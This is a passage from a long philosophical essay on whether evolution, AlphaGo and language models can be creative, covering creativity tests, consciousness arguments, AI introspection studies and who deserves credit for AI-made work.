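
- It combines, explores or transforms, as in the table.
- It is sensitive to context. How a lineage evolves depends on its surroundings and on what it has inherited.
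- It is spontaneous, which they connect with being hard to predict. Nobody who had seen only the ancestral skull would have expected Hellboy's.
- It prompts inquiry, because people who see the results want to know how they came about.

People meet these conditions by having goals and understanding what they are doing. But Currie and Turner think that goals and understanding are only a "vehicle" for creativity. They take this idea from Gaut, who says that although people often use imagination to create, it doesn't follow that creativity requires it.

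Gaut can reply that purpose is different from imagination, and the distinction alone doesn't settle which features are mere vehicles. Currie and Turner rely more on the argument that we lose little if we drop the requirement of intention. We can still find evolution's products surprising, valuable and worth investigating, and we lose only a reason to praise evolution, which hardly anyone wanted to do. They would also settle for two kinds of creativity, one intentional and one not, and they rightly say that this would be a major concession from their opponents.

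Of the four conditions, exploration and sensitivity to context are the two that mostly separate evolution from a lightning bolt. A bolt that splits one tree and spares its neighbour is also hard to predict and may well prompt inquiry.

### Why selection isn't luck

Mutation is largely random, so calling evolution creative can sound like calling spilled paint creative. The biologist Richard Dawkins gave the best-known answer in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), using Hamlet's line "Methinks it is like a weasel". With its spaces, the line has 28 characters, and each could be any of 27 symbols (26 letters and a space). The chance of getting it in one random draw is

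(1/27)²⁸ ≈ 1 in 10⁴⁰

A computer that drew a billion phrases a second would need, on average, several hundred thousand billion billion years.

Dawkins's program started with a random phrase, made many copies with occasional errors, kept the copy most like a target line from Hamlet, and repeated the process with that copy. It reached the line in 43 generations on the first run, and in 64 and 41 on two more.

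To see why this is so much faster, suppose each generation has 100 copies, and each character in a copy has a 5% chance of being redrawn at random. The first phrase will have about one character right. Each copy then has roughly a 1 in 20 chance of gaining a correct character without losing one, so at least one of the 100 copies will almost certainly be an improvement. Progress slows later because there are fewer wrong characters left to fix, and a redraw is more likely to spoil a correct one. When only one character is wrong, each generation has about a 5% chance of producing the full phrase, so that step takes about 20 generations. The whole run usually takes fewer than 100 generations, or 10,000 copies.

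A random draw has to get all 28 characters right at once, while selection builds on partial successes, so its result isn't a fluke even though every change arose by chance.

Dawkins warned that the example is misleading because evolution has no target phrase. The program compares each copy with a line that Shakespeare had already written, so it can't produce anything new. A half-correct copy of Hamlet's line is gibberish, and it survives only because the program already contains the answer. In nature, selection favours a change only if it helps the organisms that have it at the time. The example therefore answers the objection about luck, but it is no evidence that selection creates anything.

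### Evolving designs that nobody had thought of

Digital evolution is better evidence. A programmer specifies a test but not the solution, and the program copies, varies and selects designs according to how well they do on the test. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and selected the ones that moved fastest. Some grew tall and fell over, which gave them a high speed.

Two years later Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip that could distinguish a low tone from a high one. Some parts of the finished circuit had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit stopped working properly when he disabled them. It apparently relied on physical effects that engineers normally try to keep out of a design. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with an evolved antenna that looked like a bent paper clip.

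*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, collects dozens of such stories. They are good stories partly because people remember the odd results and forget the dull runs. Sims's falling creatures did well only because his test had a loophole, so their value is doubtful. The antenna was both new and valuable, since it worked in space.

The antenna might still meet the agency condition, because the engineers intended to get one. But neither they nor the program intended that particular shape. If a general intention to get an antenna is enough, the condition is much weaker than it sounds. Natural evolution is the clearer test because it had no engineers.

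### Is human thinking blind too?

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that human creativity works by "blind variation and selective retention". On his theory, a thinker needs a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them and a way to keep the ones selected. The variations are "blind" because the thinker produces them without knowing in advance which will succeed, though they need not all be equally likely. Campbell quoted at length Poincaré's account of a sleepless night when crowds of ideas collided in his mind, which fits the theory well.

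Currie and Turner describe a songwriter who fills notebooks with haphazard lyrics and uses only a few. They point out that, on Campbell's theory, she might be creative because she generates and tests lyrics, not because of her intentions. But she deliberately chooses which lyrics to use. Unless that choice can also happen without intention, the theory removes intention only from generating the lyrics.

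The main objection is that human variation isn't blind. De Mestral judged that nylon would suit the task because it lasts longer than cotton, rather than trying materials at random. Campbell answered that such knowledge comes from earlier blind trials and saves people from repeating them, and that anyone who goes beyond what is already known has to guess.

That may be true, but it makes the theory a much weaker claim. If a "blind" idea is just one that nobody yet knows will work, then nearly everyone agrees that discovery involves blind ideas, including Gaut, whose ignorance principle is similar. Dean Simonton, the theory's most persistent defender, came to treat blindness as a matter of degree.

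Liane Gabora raised a different objection in "Creative Thought as a Non-Darwinian Evolutionary Process" (2005). Natural selection needs a population of separate variants, whereas a thinker often has a single vague idea that changes as they consider it. If Gabora is right, people and evolution produce new things in different ways, but it doesn't follow that only people are creative.

### Move 37

AlphaGo combined guided guesses with a great deal of testing. In March 2016, it won its second game against Lee Sedol, in which it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge on move 37. A Go proverb recommends the fourth line for influence and the third for territory. *AI's Language Problem* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) calls the stone's position seemingly ridiculous.

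Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, explains how the program chose its moves. A Go position allows about 250 moves, and the game has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so no computer can check them all. AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks:

- The policy network suggested moves. It learned from 28.4 million positions in games between strong human players until it could predict their next move 56% of the time. It then played many millions of games against earlier versions of itself, and training adjusted it towards the moves that won.
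- The value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. It learned from 30 million positions, each from a different self-played game, because with several positions from the same game it tended to memorise the result.

During a match, AlphaGo used the networks to build a tree of possible continuations. In each round, it followed a promising line, added a move, quickly played out the rest of the game and combined the result with the value network's estimate. It then used the combined score to update its evaluation of every position along the line. The search also favoured moves it had rarely tried, so it could leave the paths that human players would take. After many rounds, AlphaGo played the move it had explored most often.

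DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, said the program had estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000, so imitation doesn't explain the move. AlphaGo played it because it scored well in simulated games and with the value network, which had learned from self-play. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and beat this version 100 games to 0.

Halina asks whether AlphaGo has what psychologists call insight in animals, the ability to reach a complete solution without trial and error. Some ravens, when they first see food hanging from a long string, pull up a length, hold it underfoot and repeat until they reach the food. Psychologists usually explain insight by the animal's ability to simulate actions before trying them and to understand general properties, such as stiffness or weight, that carry over to new problems. Insight is hard to establish.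 A crow called Betty became famous in 2002 for bending a straight wire into a hook, but researchers later found that wild crows of her species make hooked tools anyway.

In Halina's view, AlphaGo has something like the ability to simulate, because it tests moves in imagined games before choosing one. But it has no general understanding. For example, it can't adapt to Tibetan Go, which gives extra points for holding all four corners, while a human player can do so at once. Programs like AlphaGo have this limitation, though it would be hard to claim that language models that write sonnets and prove theorems do too.

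Halina still credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity, because it changed how people think about a game they had played for 3,000 years. Players used to call the second line "the route to defeat", and they now study an AlphaGo sequence that crawls along it. One objection is that AlphaGo transformed the players' conceptual space, not its own. The proverb had never constrained the program, so for the program the discovery may have been exploration rather than transformation. But Boden defines a conceptual space as a way of thinking that a social group shares, which favours Halina's description.

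AlphaGo's move 37 is a weaker example of creation without agency than the dinosaurs. AlphaGo may have had no intentions, but it compared moves by where they were likely to lead, while evolution involves no such foresight.

### Judging by the product

Currie and Turner also offer a product-first view, on which a process is creative if its products are worth engaging with aesthetically and learning how they came about deepens that engagement. For example, collectors decide whether a ceratopsid skull is worth digging up, preparators decide when it looks good enough to display, and visitors compare it with other skulls. Velcro is a harder case because people value it for being useful, but Currie and Turner suggest that judging something well suited to its purpose may itself be an aesthetic judgement.

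But almost anything can be worth this sort of attention, perhaps even a mud puddle to someone in the right mood. The Valles Caldera in New Mexico, an ancient volcanic crater with grassy meadows inside, is beautiful and fascinating, so the view implies that the geological processes that formed it were creative.

One of Currie and Turner's three replies is that not everything that could receive aesthetic attention does, since museums prepare and display skulls but not puddles. On this view, whether a process is creative depends on what people happen to do afterwards, so the processes that formed puddles would become creative if puddles came into fashion.

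Another reply is to accept that nonliving processes can be creative too. Museums also display gemstones and meteorites, and once we stop requiring an agent, it is hard to see why we should require life. This is consistent, but it has a serious drawback. Currie and Turner accept that someone who thrashes about in a dark room full of paint and happens to make a brilliant picture has set off a creative process, though one that deserves no praise. That gives up the distinction between selection and luck, which was the strongest part of their case that evolution is creative.

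Their remaining reply, which seems the most promising, is to count only engagement that leads us to ask about the process and find something like flair in it. Evolution passes this test, and the puddle presumably fails. The caldera probably fails too, because a volcano doesn't keep its better craters and build on them. But then which products count depends on the process, so the view is no longer really product-first.

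### Language models on creativity tests

Creativity tests are product-first in practice, because they score the answers and ignore how anyone arrived at them. Researchers often give language models the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. Software represents each word as a direction in space, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The score is the average, over all pairs of words, of

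100 × (1 − cosine of the angle between them)

If the three pairs in a three-word list had cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the pairs would score 90, 80 and 70, and the list would score 80, about the human average.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025. Several models beat the average person, but none reached the average of the top half. *Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen, Uzzi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models against about 10,000 people. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) reports that people did slightly better on average in that study, and that the best performers far outscored every model.

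Newer and larger language models don't seem to be moving far ahead in divergent creativity. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared them with 26,585 people, whose average score was 80.86. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, and the same happened when the models wrote film synopses. The sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models were estimates, but the pattern remained when those models were excluded.

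On a different test, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, AI systems did better than people on average. According to *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, the AI systems also had a significant lead when both were judged by their best answers. The researchers thought the instructions and time limit had put people at a disadvantage, and after they changed both, the lead in best answers was no longer significant.

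In a 2023 study, GPT-4 took the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, the most widely used creativity tests, in eight sessions. In its best session, it matched or beat the best of 24 students on every criterion. Langland-Hassan says that, given these results, anyone who denies that GPT-4 is creative has to say that the tests are invalid or that they are valid only for people. He finds both options awkward.

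There is good reason to think that, at least on the word task, a score means something different for a machine than for a person. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) wrote a simple program that picks words by the distances between them. It scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and language models 81.1. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) measured distance differently and found that nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database outscored every family of models they tested. The task scores only how different the words are from each other, so it covers the "new" in "new and valuable" but not the "valuable".

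Even for people, the evidence behind the task is modest. Schapiro and colleagues note that its scores correlate at about 0.3 to 0.5 with the unusual-uses test, which itself correlates at only about 0.2 with people's reported creative achievements.

Across dozens of models, however, Schapiro and colleagues found that scores on the word task predicted how well a model did on three creative writing benchmarks, even after they allowed for its general ability. But none of the tasks they examined, including this one, predicted how much a model's answers would vary when it was asked the same question repeatedly. GPT-5.4, which scored highest on the word task, used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in all 40. Among the 100,000 people, the most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of lists.

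This looks like the machine that paints the same picture forever. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets one model, with no memory of its earlier lists, against 100,000 different people. A person might also keep saying "car" if her memory were wiped each time and she were asked again 40 times, but nobody can test that. Still, training seems to be part of the cause. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after training to follow instructions. The average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words each model used across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97.

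## Does creativity need experience, feeling or a point of view?

Evolution has no feelings, and most people assume AlphaGo has none either. Some philosophers and scientists think this alone stops such processes from being creative, however good the results are.

Erik Hoel argues in *AI-art isn't art* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2022) that pictures from DALL-E, an image generator, aren't art. He compares them to rocks in a Japanese museum that happen to look like faces. Visitors enjoy the rocks, but none of the rocks is smiling, because wind and rain shaped them and neither is conscious. In Hoel's view, a thing without consciousness has no intentions, so what it makes has no meaning, and an image without meaning isn't art. He borrows from Tolstoy the idea that art passes on a feeling the artist has had, which can't happen if nobody had the feeling.

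Rocks carved by wind into the shape of a face are a poor comparison, because the wind doesn't start carving differently when the face begins to appear, whereas DALL-E paints a robot with flowers growing out of its head because somebody asked for one. Hoel could drop this comparison and still use Tolstoy's idea that art conveys a feeling, since meeting a request doesn't require having a feeling to convey. He also compares a machine's painting to a forgery. People do value a Leonardo above a copy they can't tell from it, so they care about a picture's origin. But forgers are conscious, so the comparison can't show that people care about whether the maker was conscious.

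Hoel is also writing about art, which is narrower than creativity. Velcro conveys none of de Mestral's feelings, but it was still a creative invention. If Tolstoy is right, DALL-E's pictures aren't art, but they might be creative in the way Velcro was.

Hoel's reasons for thinking that DALL-E lacks consciousness apply less well to newer systems. He says that DALL-E is active only when someone sends a request, and that activity then passes through it in one direction, while leading theories of consciousness require activity that feeds back on itself. A language model takes in the words it has already produced at every step, and an agentic AI system may do so for hours. People disagree about whether this is the kind of feedback the theories require.

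### Boden's list

Boden defines three kinds of creativity without mentioning consciousness, but people still ask whether a computer could "really" be creative. According to *Creativity and AI* (2023), a reply to her work, Boden thinks real creativity involves autonomy, intentionality, valuation, emotion and consciousness. "Intentionality" here has its philosophical meaning, the way a thought or word is about something, whereas Hoel uses it to mean purpose.

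Boden considers the question philosophical and currently unanswerable. It depends on what meaning is, on whether a science of consciousness is possible and on whether people could ever accept a computer into the human moral community. She warned even her youngest readers not to expect definitive answers in their lifetimes. New Art Examiner's *Creativity Art Three Roads to Surprise* quotes a passage in which she is content to leave the matter open.

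*Creativity and AI* objects that the list is anthropocentric. This doesn't refute the list, because a feature can be typical of people and still be necessary for creativity. But the five items don't always occur together. A system might be autonomous and feel nothing, and a secretary taking dictation is fully conscious but has little autonomy over the words. So anyone who thinks real creativity takes more than new and valuable results has to say which item it requires and why.

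### Creativity as a kind of experience

Nanay, in *An experiential account of creativity*, argues that creativity needs consciousness. He first separates creativity from originality, which is a property of products. Suppose a class has to find a number between 1 and 999. One pupil tries every number in turn, and another spots a shortcut. Only the second has thought creatively, although everyone gets the same answer.

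Nanay doubts that any one mechanism separates creative thinking from the mechanical kind. Some creative thinking recombines old ideas and some changes the rules, and he thinks these processes have no more in common than the various brain processes of people in love. What they share is how they feel to the thinker. On his rough definition, a mental process is creative if and only if it produces an idea that

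- the thinker experiences as something she had not taken to be possible before,
- really is something she had not taken to be possible, and not something she had forgotten, and
- she doesn't experience as learned from somebody else.

Whether Charles Goodyear was creative in using sulphur to treat rubber depends on how he came to try it. He wasn't if he was trying every substance on the shelf and sulphur came next, but he was if he had run out of ideas and then sulphur occurred to him. Nanay concludes that computers can be creative only if they can have experiences, though he allows that they might produce original things without any.

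The definition explains why ideas so often seem to happen to people, who suddenly find themselves considering a possibility they hadn't considered a moment earlier. But Nanay's argument about the variety of mechanisms concerns how ideas arise, not how a thinker registers them once they have arrived. A program could record the options it has considered and mark an option as new if it isn't in the record. The mark would be accurate and would carry much the same information as the experience. If the mark still isn't enough for creativity, that must be because nobody feels anything, and the variety of mechanisms gives no reason to think creativity requires feeling. Nanay also says that brain processes, not the experiences, cause the ideas, so even on his account new ideas could presumably arrive without the experience that makes them creative.

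Trumbull, in *Consciousness is the only truly creative thing in the universe* (2026), gives consciousness a larger role in creativity. She thinks computational models of the mind can't account for genuine novelty, which is more than recombining existing elements. Following Plato, she describes the mind as something that moves itself. When people hesitate between alternatives and then choose, they don't experience themselves as running a program.

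But they wouldn't feel it even if they were running one, just as they don't feel their neurons firing. It is also hard to say what counts as mere recombination. *Hamlet* recombines the letters of the alphabet, and whether that makes it any less new depends on the size of the pieces. Trumbull adds that people are often surprised by what they do when they choose, but this fits at least as well with the view that much of the work happens outside awareness.

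### A composer who feels nothing

Suppose a composer, Nora, is writing a string quartet. She drafts a slow movement, plays it through and decides the cello comes in too early. She moves the entry, dislikes the result and cuts the whole passage.

In a thought experiment, Nora has a functional duplicate that has no conscious experience. Every state that plays a causal role in Nora has a counterpart in the duplicate, with the same causes and effects. The duplicate has never heard Nora's music, so it isn't copying. It drafts the same movement, moves the same entry and cuts the same bars, and if someone asks why, it replies that the passage was sentimental.

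Someone who calls Nora creative but not the duplicate can't appeal to most of the usual reasons. The duplicate's quartet is as new and as good as hers, and the duplicate learns, rejects drafts and responds to criticism exactly as she does. That leaves only experience, which in this story doesn't affect the music. So this person has to hold that "creative", like "in pain", refers to an inner condition that no behaviour guarantees.

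This view is consistent. Nanay would call the quartet original and the process uncreative, and Hoel would say that the music passes on no feeling. But experience would then explain nothing about how Nora wrote a good quartet, and a biographer with all the sketchbooks couldn't work out which of the two composers was the creative one. That seems a serious problem if the word "creative" is supposed to help explain where good work comes from, though a smaller one for someone who mainly wants to know whether a conscious being wrote the music.

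Other philosophers say the duplicate is impossible. Functionalists think that to have an experience is to have states with the right causes and effects, so the duplicate must feel whatever Nora feels. David Chalmers, who rejects that theory, reached a similar conclusion in 1995 by imagining a gradual change. Suppose surgeons replace Nora's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. She still behaves and describes her experiences as before. If those experiences were fading, she would be a rational person who was wrong about nearly everything she felt. Chalmers found this implausible and concluded that, under the actual laws of nature, systems with the same organisation have the same experiences.

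If either view is right, anything organised like Nora has experiences because of that organisation. The same organisation makes it good at composing, so its having experiences doesn't show that composing also requires experience.

Another answer is that the duplicate would fail at its work, because a composer who couldn't *feel* that the cello came in too early wouldn't move the entry. Anyone who defends this answer has to name a step that requires feeling, and it is hard to see what that step would be. To move the entry, the duplicate needs only a state that registers it as too early and prompts a change.

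None of this settles whether present AI systems are creative. A language model isn't a duplicate of anyone, and it may lack some of the steps that Nora and her duplicate share.

### Could running a program produce experience?

Bishop, in *Consciousness and Creativity*, thinks that no computer will have experiences merely because of the program it runs. He calls his argument "Dancing with Pixies". In outline, it goes like this:

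1. Suppose that running a certain program is enough for experience.
2. Given a fixed input, the program goes through a fixed series of states, such as A, B, A, C.
3. A rock also goes through a series of states, as its atoms move. Count its first and third states as A, its second as B and its fourth as C, and the rock has gone through the same series.
4. So the rock has the experience too, and so does practically everything else.
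5. That is absurd, so running a program isn't enough for experience.

The third step uses the same freedom of interpretation as reading a half adder's low voltage as 1. The usual reply is that the rock isn't running the program, because it wouldn't have gone into different states if the input had been different. Bishop answers that what a machine feels now can't depend on what it would have done with inputs it never received. But each state of a computer causes the next, while we chose the labels for the rock's states afterwards. Someone who thinks experience depends on causes can accept that the labels match and still deny that the rock feels anything.

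Even if Bishop is right, a computer with Nora's organisation would be the unfeeling duplicate, and we would still have to decide whether it was creative. What Bishop calls strong computational creativity requires consciousness, autonomy, genuine understanding and the ability to produce and maintain oneself. A system with only weak computational creativity simulates human creative processes, and he thinks any creativity it shows is a projection of its engineer's intellect, judgement and desire. That is hard to believe of AlphaGo, whose engineers couldn't have found its moves.

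### Does somebody have to care?

The duplicate puts pressure on the claim that experience is needed to produce good work. A better objection starts from the fact that Nora also has to decide which of her bars are good:

1. Creating something includes judging that the result is good.
2. Judging that it is good, and not merely sorting it, requires that the result matter to the judge.
3. Nothing matters to a thing that feels nothing.
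4. So a thing that feels nothing can't create.

Brainard doubts whether anything matters to ChatGPT. Matravers, in *There's no such thing as AI art*, contrasts a human artist, who stakes something on each decision, with an AI system, which stakes nothing.

Suppose a program writes a thousand melodies and keeps the one scored highest by a neural network that has learned from listeners' ratings. If an engineer reverses the scores, the program will keep the melody that originally scored lowest. Nora would refuse an operation that made her prefer bad cello parts, because she cares about her standards as well as about the quartet. She also keeps revising when nobody is waiting for the piece, sometimes decides that her standard was wrong, and is miserable when the piece fails.

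Only the misery plainly involves feeling. The rest is a pattern of choices over time, and her duplicate has the same pattern. If "matter" in the argument means this pattern, the third premise is doubtful, because something without feelings could have the pattern, even though the melody program doesn't. If "matter" means feeling, the second premise is doubtful. A pianist with severe depression may get nothing from music for months and still hear that a chord is wrong, and an editor who is sick of sonnets can still pick the best one from a pile.

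The pianist probably relies on an ear she trained when music still moved her. The melody program also depends on past feeling, since listeners gave high ratings to tunes they liked. But its standards grew out of other people's responses, whereas hers grew out of her own. That difference is a good reason to hesitate over the program, but it doesn't show that a judge has to feel anything while judging.

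The objection is also stronger in some fields than in others. A program can check whether a game of Go has been won or a step in a proof is valid, even if nobody cares about the result. There is no such test for a quartet, and its quality depends at least partly on what people come to care about.

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi distinguish two kinds of creativity. Functionalist creativity concerns observable qualities of the results, such as whether they are new, surprising and valuable. Ontological creativity concerns the process, the person and the surroundings. They think agentic AI systems have some of the first kind but fall short of the second in three ways. The systems have no interest of their own in a task, don't keep learning from what they do, and lack intentions and a personality. Franceschelli and Musolesi link these shortcomings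 to a lack of consciousness and self-awareness. They conclude that intelligence may be enough to do something creative, but that being creative in the ontological sense also requires sentience.

It isn't obvious that one lack explains all three. A system could go on learning and feel nothing. People can also lose most of their ability to learn and remain conscious and creative. The American illustrator Lonni Sue Johnson became unable to form most new memories after a brain infection in 2007, but she went on to make new drawings. Interest in the task is harder to separate from experience. Engineers can reward a program for exploring what is unfamiliar, but Franceschelli and Musolesi call this a synthetic version of motivation. In people, they say, motivation means finding a task enjoyable or changing it until it is. This requires experience if enjoyment has to be felt, but not if choosing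 and reshaping one's own tasks is enough.

### Explaining one's own work

Amy Kind proposes a requirement that is easier to test. Langland-Hassan quotes her as saying that we know other people have used their imagination partly because they can describe how they worked. We may therefore have to wait to judge machines until they can explain how they reached their results. This would require self-awareness, which a system might have without feeling anything.

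In a review of Amy Kind's *Imagination and Creative Thinking*, Savčić (2024) reports that, for Kind, the question of whether a machine can be creative can reduce to whether it can have imagination. That fits badly with one of Kind's own examples, in which Marisol solves a difficult mathematical problem in an unusual way, but each step comes so naturally that she needn't have imagined anything. If Marisol can be creative without imagination, we need a further reason to require it of a machine that proves theorems.

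GPT-4 failed Kind's test in 2023 when it gave the wrong rhyme scheme for its own poem. People often fail it too. In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Most participants missed the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a 2006 study that found few systematic differences between people's explanations of real choices and of switched ones.

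It adds the qualification that people are better at reporting what they were attending to than at explaining why they decided as they did. So we can probably trust Nora when she says that she tried the cello two bars later, but her statement that she cut the passage *because* it was sentimental is less reliable.

Researchers have begun to test models' reports about themselves without simply taking the model's word. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, often before they had written anything that could have revealed it to them.

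Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to authorship. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant it. The model called it an accident. When he also added the internal activity that represents "bread" to the model's processing before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as its own. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal states, not just on the text. Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail such tests, and that the experiments don't show whether they have experiences.

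Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to choose on behalf of invented characters. One character might be buying a washing machine and care a lot about noise and a little about price. The model saw only the choices, not the preferences behind them. The researchers later asked it how much weight each feature had and measured how closely its answers correlated with the weights implied by its own choices.

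| Stage of training | How well its choices fitted the character | How well its account fitted its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences, yet its descriptions became accurate. In further tests on 32 pairs of models, those that described their preferences accurately relied more on the same parts of the network for choosing and for reporting. This suggests that their reports drew on whatever guided their choices.

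The earlier stage poses a problem for Kind's requirement because the model already chose well but explained its choices poorly, so the skill didn't depend on being able to explain it. An accurate explanation can still be good evidence that a system has the skill, and Kind may want only that evidence.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models that had learned to explain their own behaviour could describe it better than the explanations they had learned from did. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. For example, when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their stated judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

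### A point of view

Langland-Hassan suspects that if present AI systems lack something creativity needs, it is an individual perspective. An image generator that has learned from nearly every picture on the internet may have no voice of its own. He leaves open whether models that learn from a small, carefully chosen collection would give a stronger impression of an individual viewpoint. They would probably have a recognisable style, but that alone wouldn't give them a view about anything.

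The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly holds that creativity requires a point of view, in *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019). He thinks Schoenberg was a great innovator because listeners could find in his new way of composing a vision of what the world should be. Kelly accepts that an algorithm that modifies its own rules could produce music just as strange. But he argues that we can't accept such music as expressing a vision of human good once we know an algorithm produced it.

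Kelly requires that we be able to interpret a work as a response to what society needs, and he thinks this is proper only when a human being made it. He doesn't require the artist to respond *consciously*, so his objection differs from Hoel's. A molecule-for-molecule copy of a person would count as human, but a silicon copy of Nora apparently wouldn't, since he says that we would need new materials and not just new algorithms. If the response needn't be conscious, it is hard to see why the material should matter. He supports his view with the example of a monkey that types *Othello* by accident, but the silicon Nora wouldn't be writing her quartet by accident.

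His claim is also narrower than the title suggests. He allows that a machine that found a clever proof might count as a creative mathematician if experts could follow the proof. There is a good case that the model that found the 3-SAT algorithm meets that standard. He denies that an argument too complicated for the best mathematicians to follow could count as a proof, because proving something means proving it *to* someone. Mathematicians nevertheless accepted the Riemann proof as correct before any of them understood it. Kelly had warned that doing this reduces mathematics to a yes or a no.

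Kelly denies that machines can change our standards of what is good. AlphaGo changed players' ideas about good moves, but a good move was still one that helped to win. In music, though, listeners could come to hear a machine's work as a vision of how to live. Kelly admits that people may one day credit machines with creativity, but says that they would then have denigrated themselves. Here he is arguing about how people ought to listen, so discovering what the machine can do, or whether it feels anything, wouldn't settle the argument.

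## Who is credited when no one seems to have made the work?

Many people would credit a machine's work to the people behind it. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She thought it might compose elaborate music, but she also wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to *originate* anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. So on her view, any originality in the music would be ours.

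Turing replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise, usually because he had been hasty in working out what they would do. He thought the objection assumed, wrongly, that someone who knows a fact sees at once everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every rule in a program without knowing what it will produce.

Surprise alone doesn't prove much, since dice surprise people too. In another, better reply, Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work hadn't simply grown from a seed that a teacher planted. If learning from others rules out originality, it does so for people as well.

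Lovelace's remark also fits learning systems badly. DeepMind's engineers knew how to order AlphaGo to learn, but not how to order it to find move 37. AlphaGo did, in a sense, only what they ordered, but a machine can follow orders in that sense and still originate something.

### Programmers, training data and prompts

In the modern version of the objection, the creativity belongs to the programmers, the people whose work became the training data, or the user who wrote the prompt. Pearson and colleagues reply that none of these people could picture the result beforehand. Some image generators also rewrite the user's prompt before using it, which further reduces the user's part. They accept that the answer may be different when one person builds, trains and prompts a small model.

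Claude found a new result about the zeta function while failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and this case fits the reply well. Anthropic calls the result an "unintended byproduct" of the original request. According to TechSpot, the human input was largely encouragement, such as telling Claude to "believe in itself", which would not make someone a co-author of a colleague's paper.

A patron who commissions a portrait of her daughter in a blue dress can't picture the finished painting either, and we credit the painter with it. A better explanation than the patron's lack of foresight is that the painter made most of the choices that make the portrait good. The case seems to support Pearson and colleagues, but lack of foresight can't be what disqualifies the patron. The painter couldn't picture the portrait exactly when she started, and on Gaut's ignorance principle no creator can.

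Sometimes those choices are in the instructions. The American artist Sol LeWitt wrote directions for wall drawings that other people carried out, and museums credit the drawings to him. A user whose prompt contains the idea that makes a story original has a similar claim, but someone who just asks for a sonnet about cheese doesn't. One could test where a good idea came from by giving the same prompt to several systems. If the idea turns up every time, it probably came from the prompt.

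The comparison with the patron is also limited because the portrait has a painter we can credit once we deny that the patron made it. If we deny that a user made the sonnet, the system may have made it, or nobody may have, as with a snowflake. Pearson and colleagues need to use their account of creative ability to decide between these possibilities, because the lack of human foresight is compatible with both.

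The people whose work was used as training data have a different kind of claim, because they gave no instructions. If a model reproduces somebody's poem, the poem is still that person's. If it has only learned from millions of poems how to write one, its debt to them looks more like a poet's debt to everything she has read. Some cases fall between these two, with a few identifiable people supplying most of the important ideas.

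The Navier–Stokes problem is one of them. The question is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they can. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, largely autonomously. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the strategy was closely related to one suggested by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

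Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also made progress on the problem but hadn't yet published it. They had been putting their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those drafts. He says he got no answer, but that he isn't accusing anyone. OpenAI first wrote that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later told *The New York Times* that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way.

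If the drafts had influenced the system, Buckmaster and Alpöge would deserve part of the credit, even if they could not have foreseen the final proof. That would not change what the agents did in those 88 hours. Crediting several people for a result therefore doesn't show that the system contributed nothing.

Even official descriptions differ on who made the proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes it to "an internal OpenAI system". The European Mathematical Society notes that the paper lists OpenAI as its author and acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

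### Whom do people call creative?

Pearson and colleagues think a theory of creativity should broadly fit the way people use the word. They counted how often the phrase "creative AI" occurs in Google's collection of digitised books, and compared it with "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". "Creative AI" became sharply more common from about 2017. Its use also rose recently in a collection of online news from 2010 to 2022.

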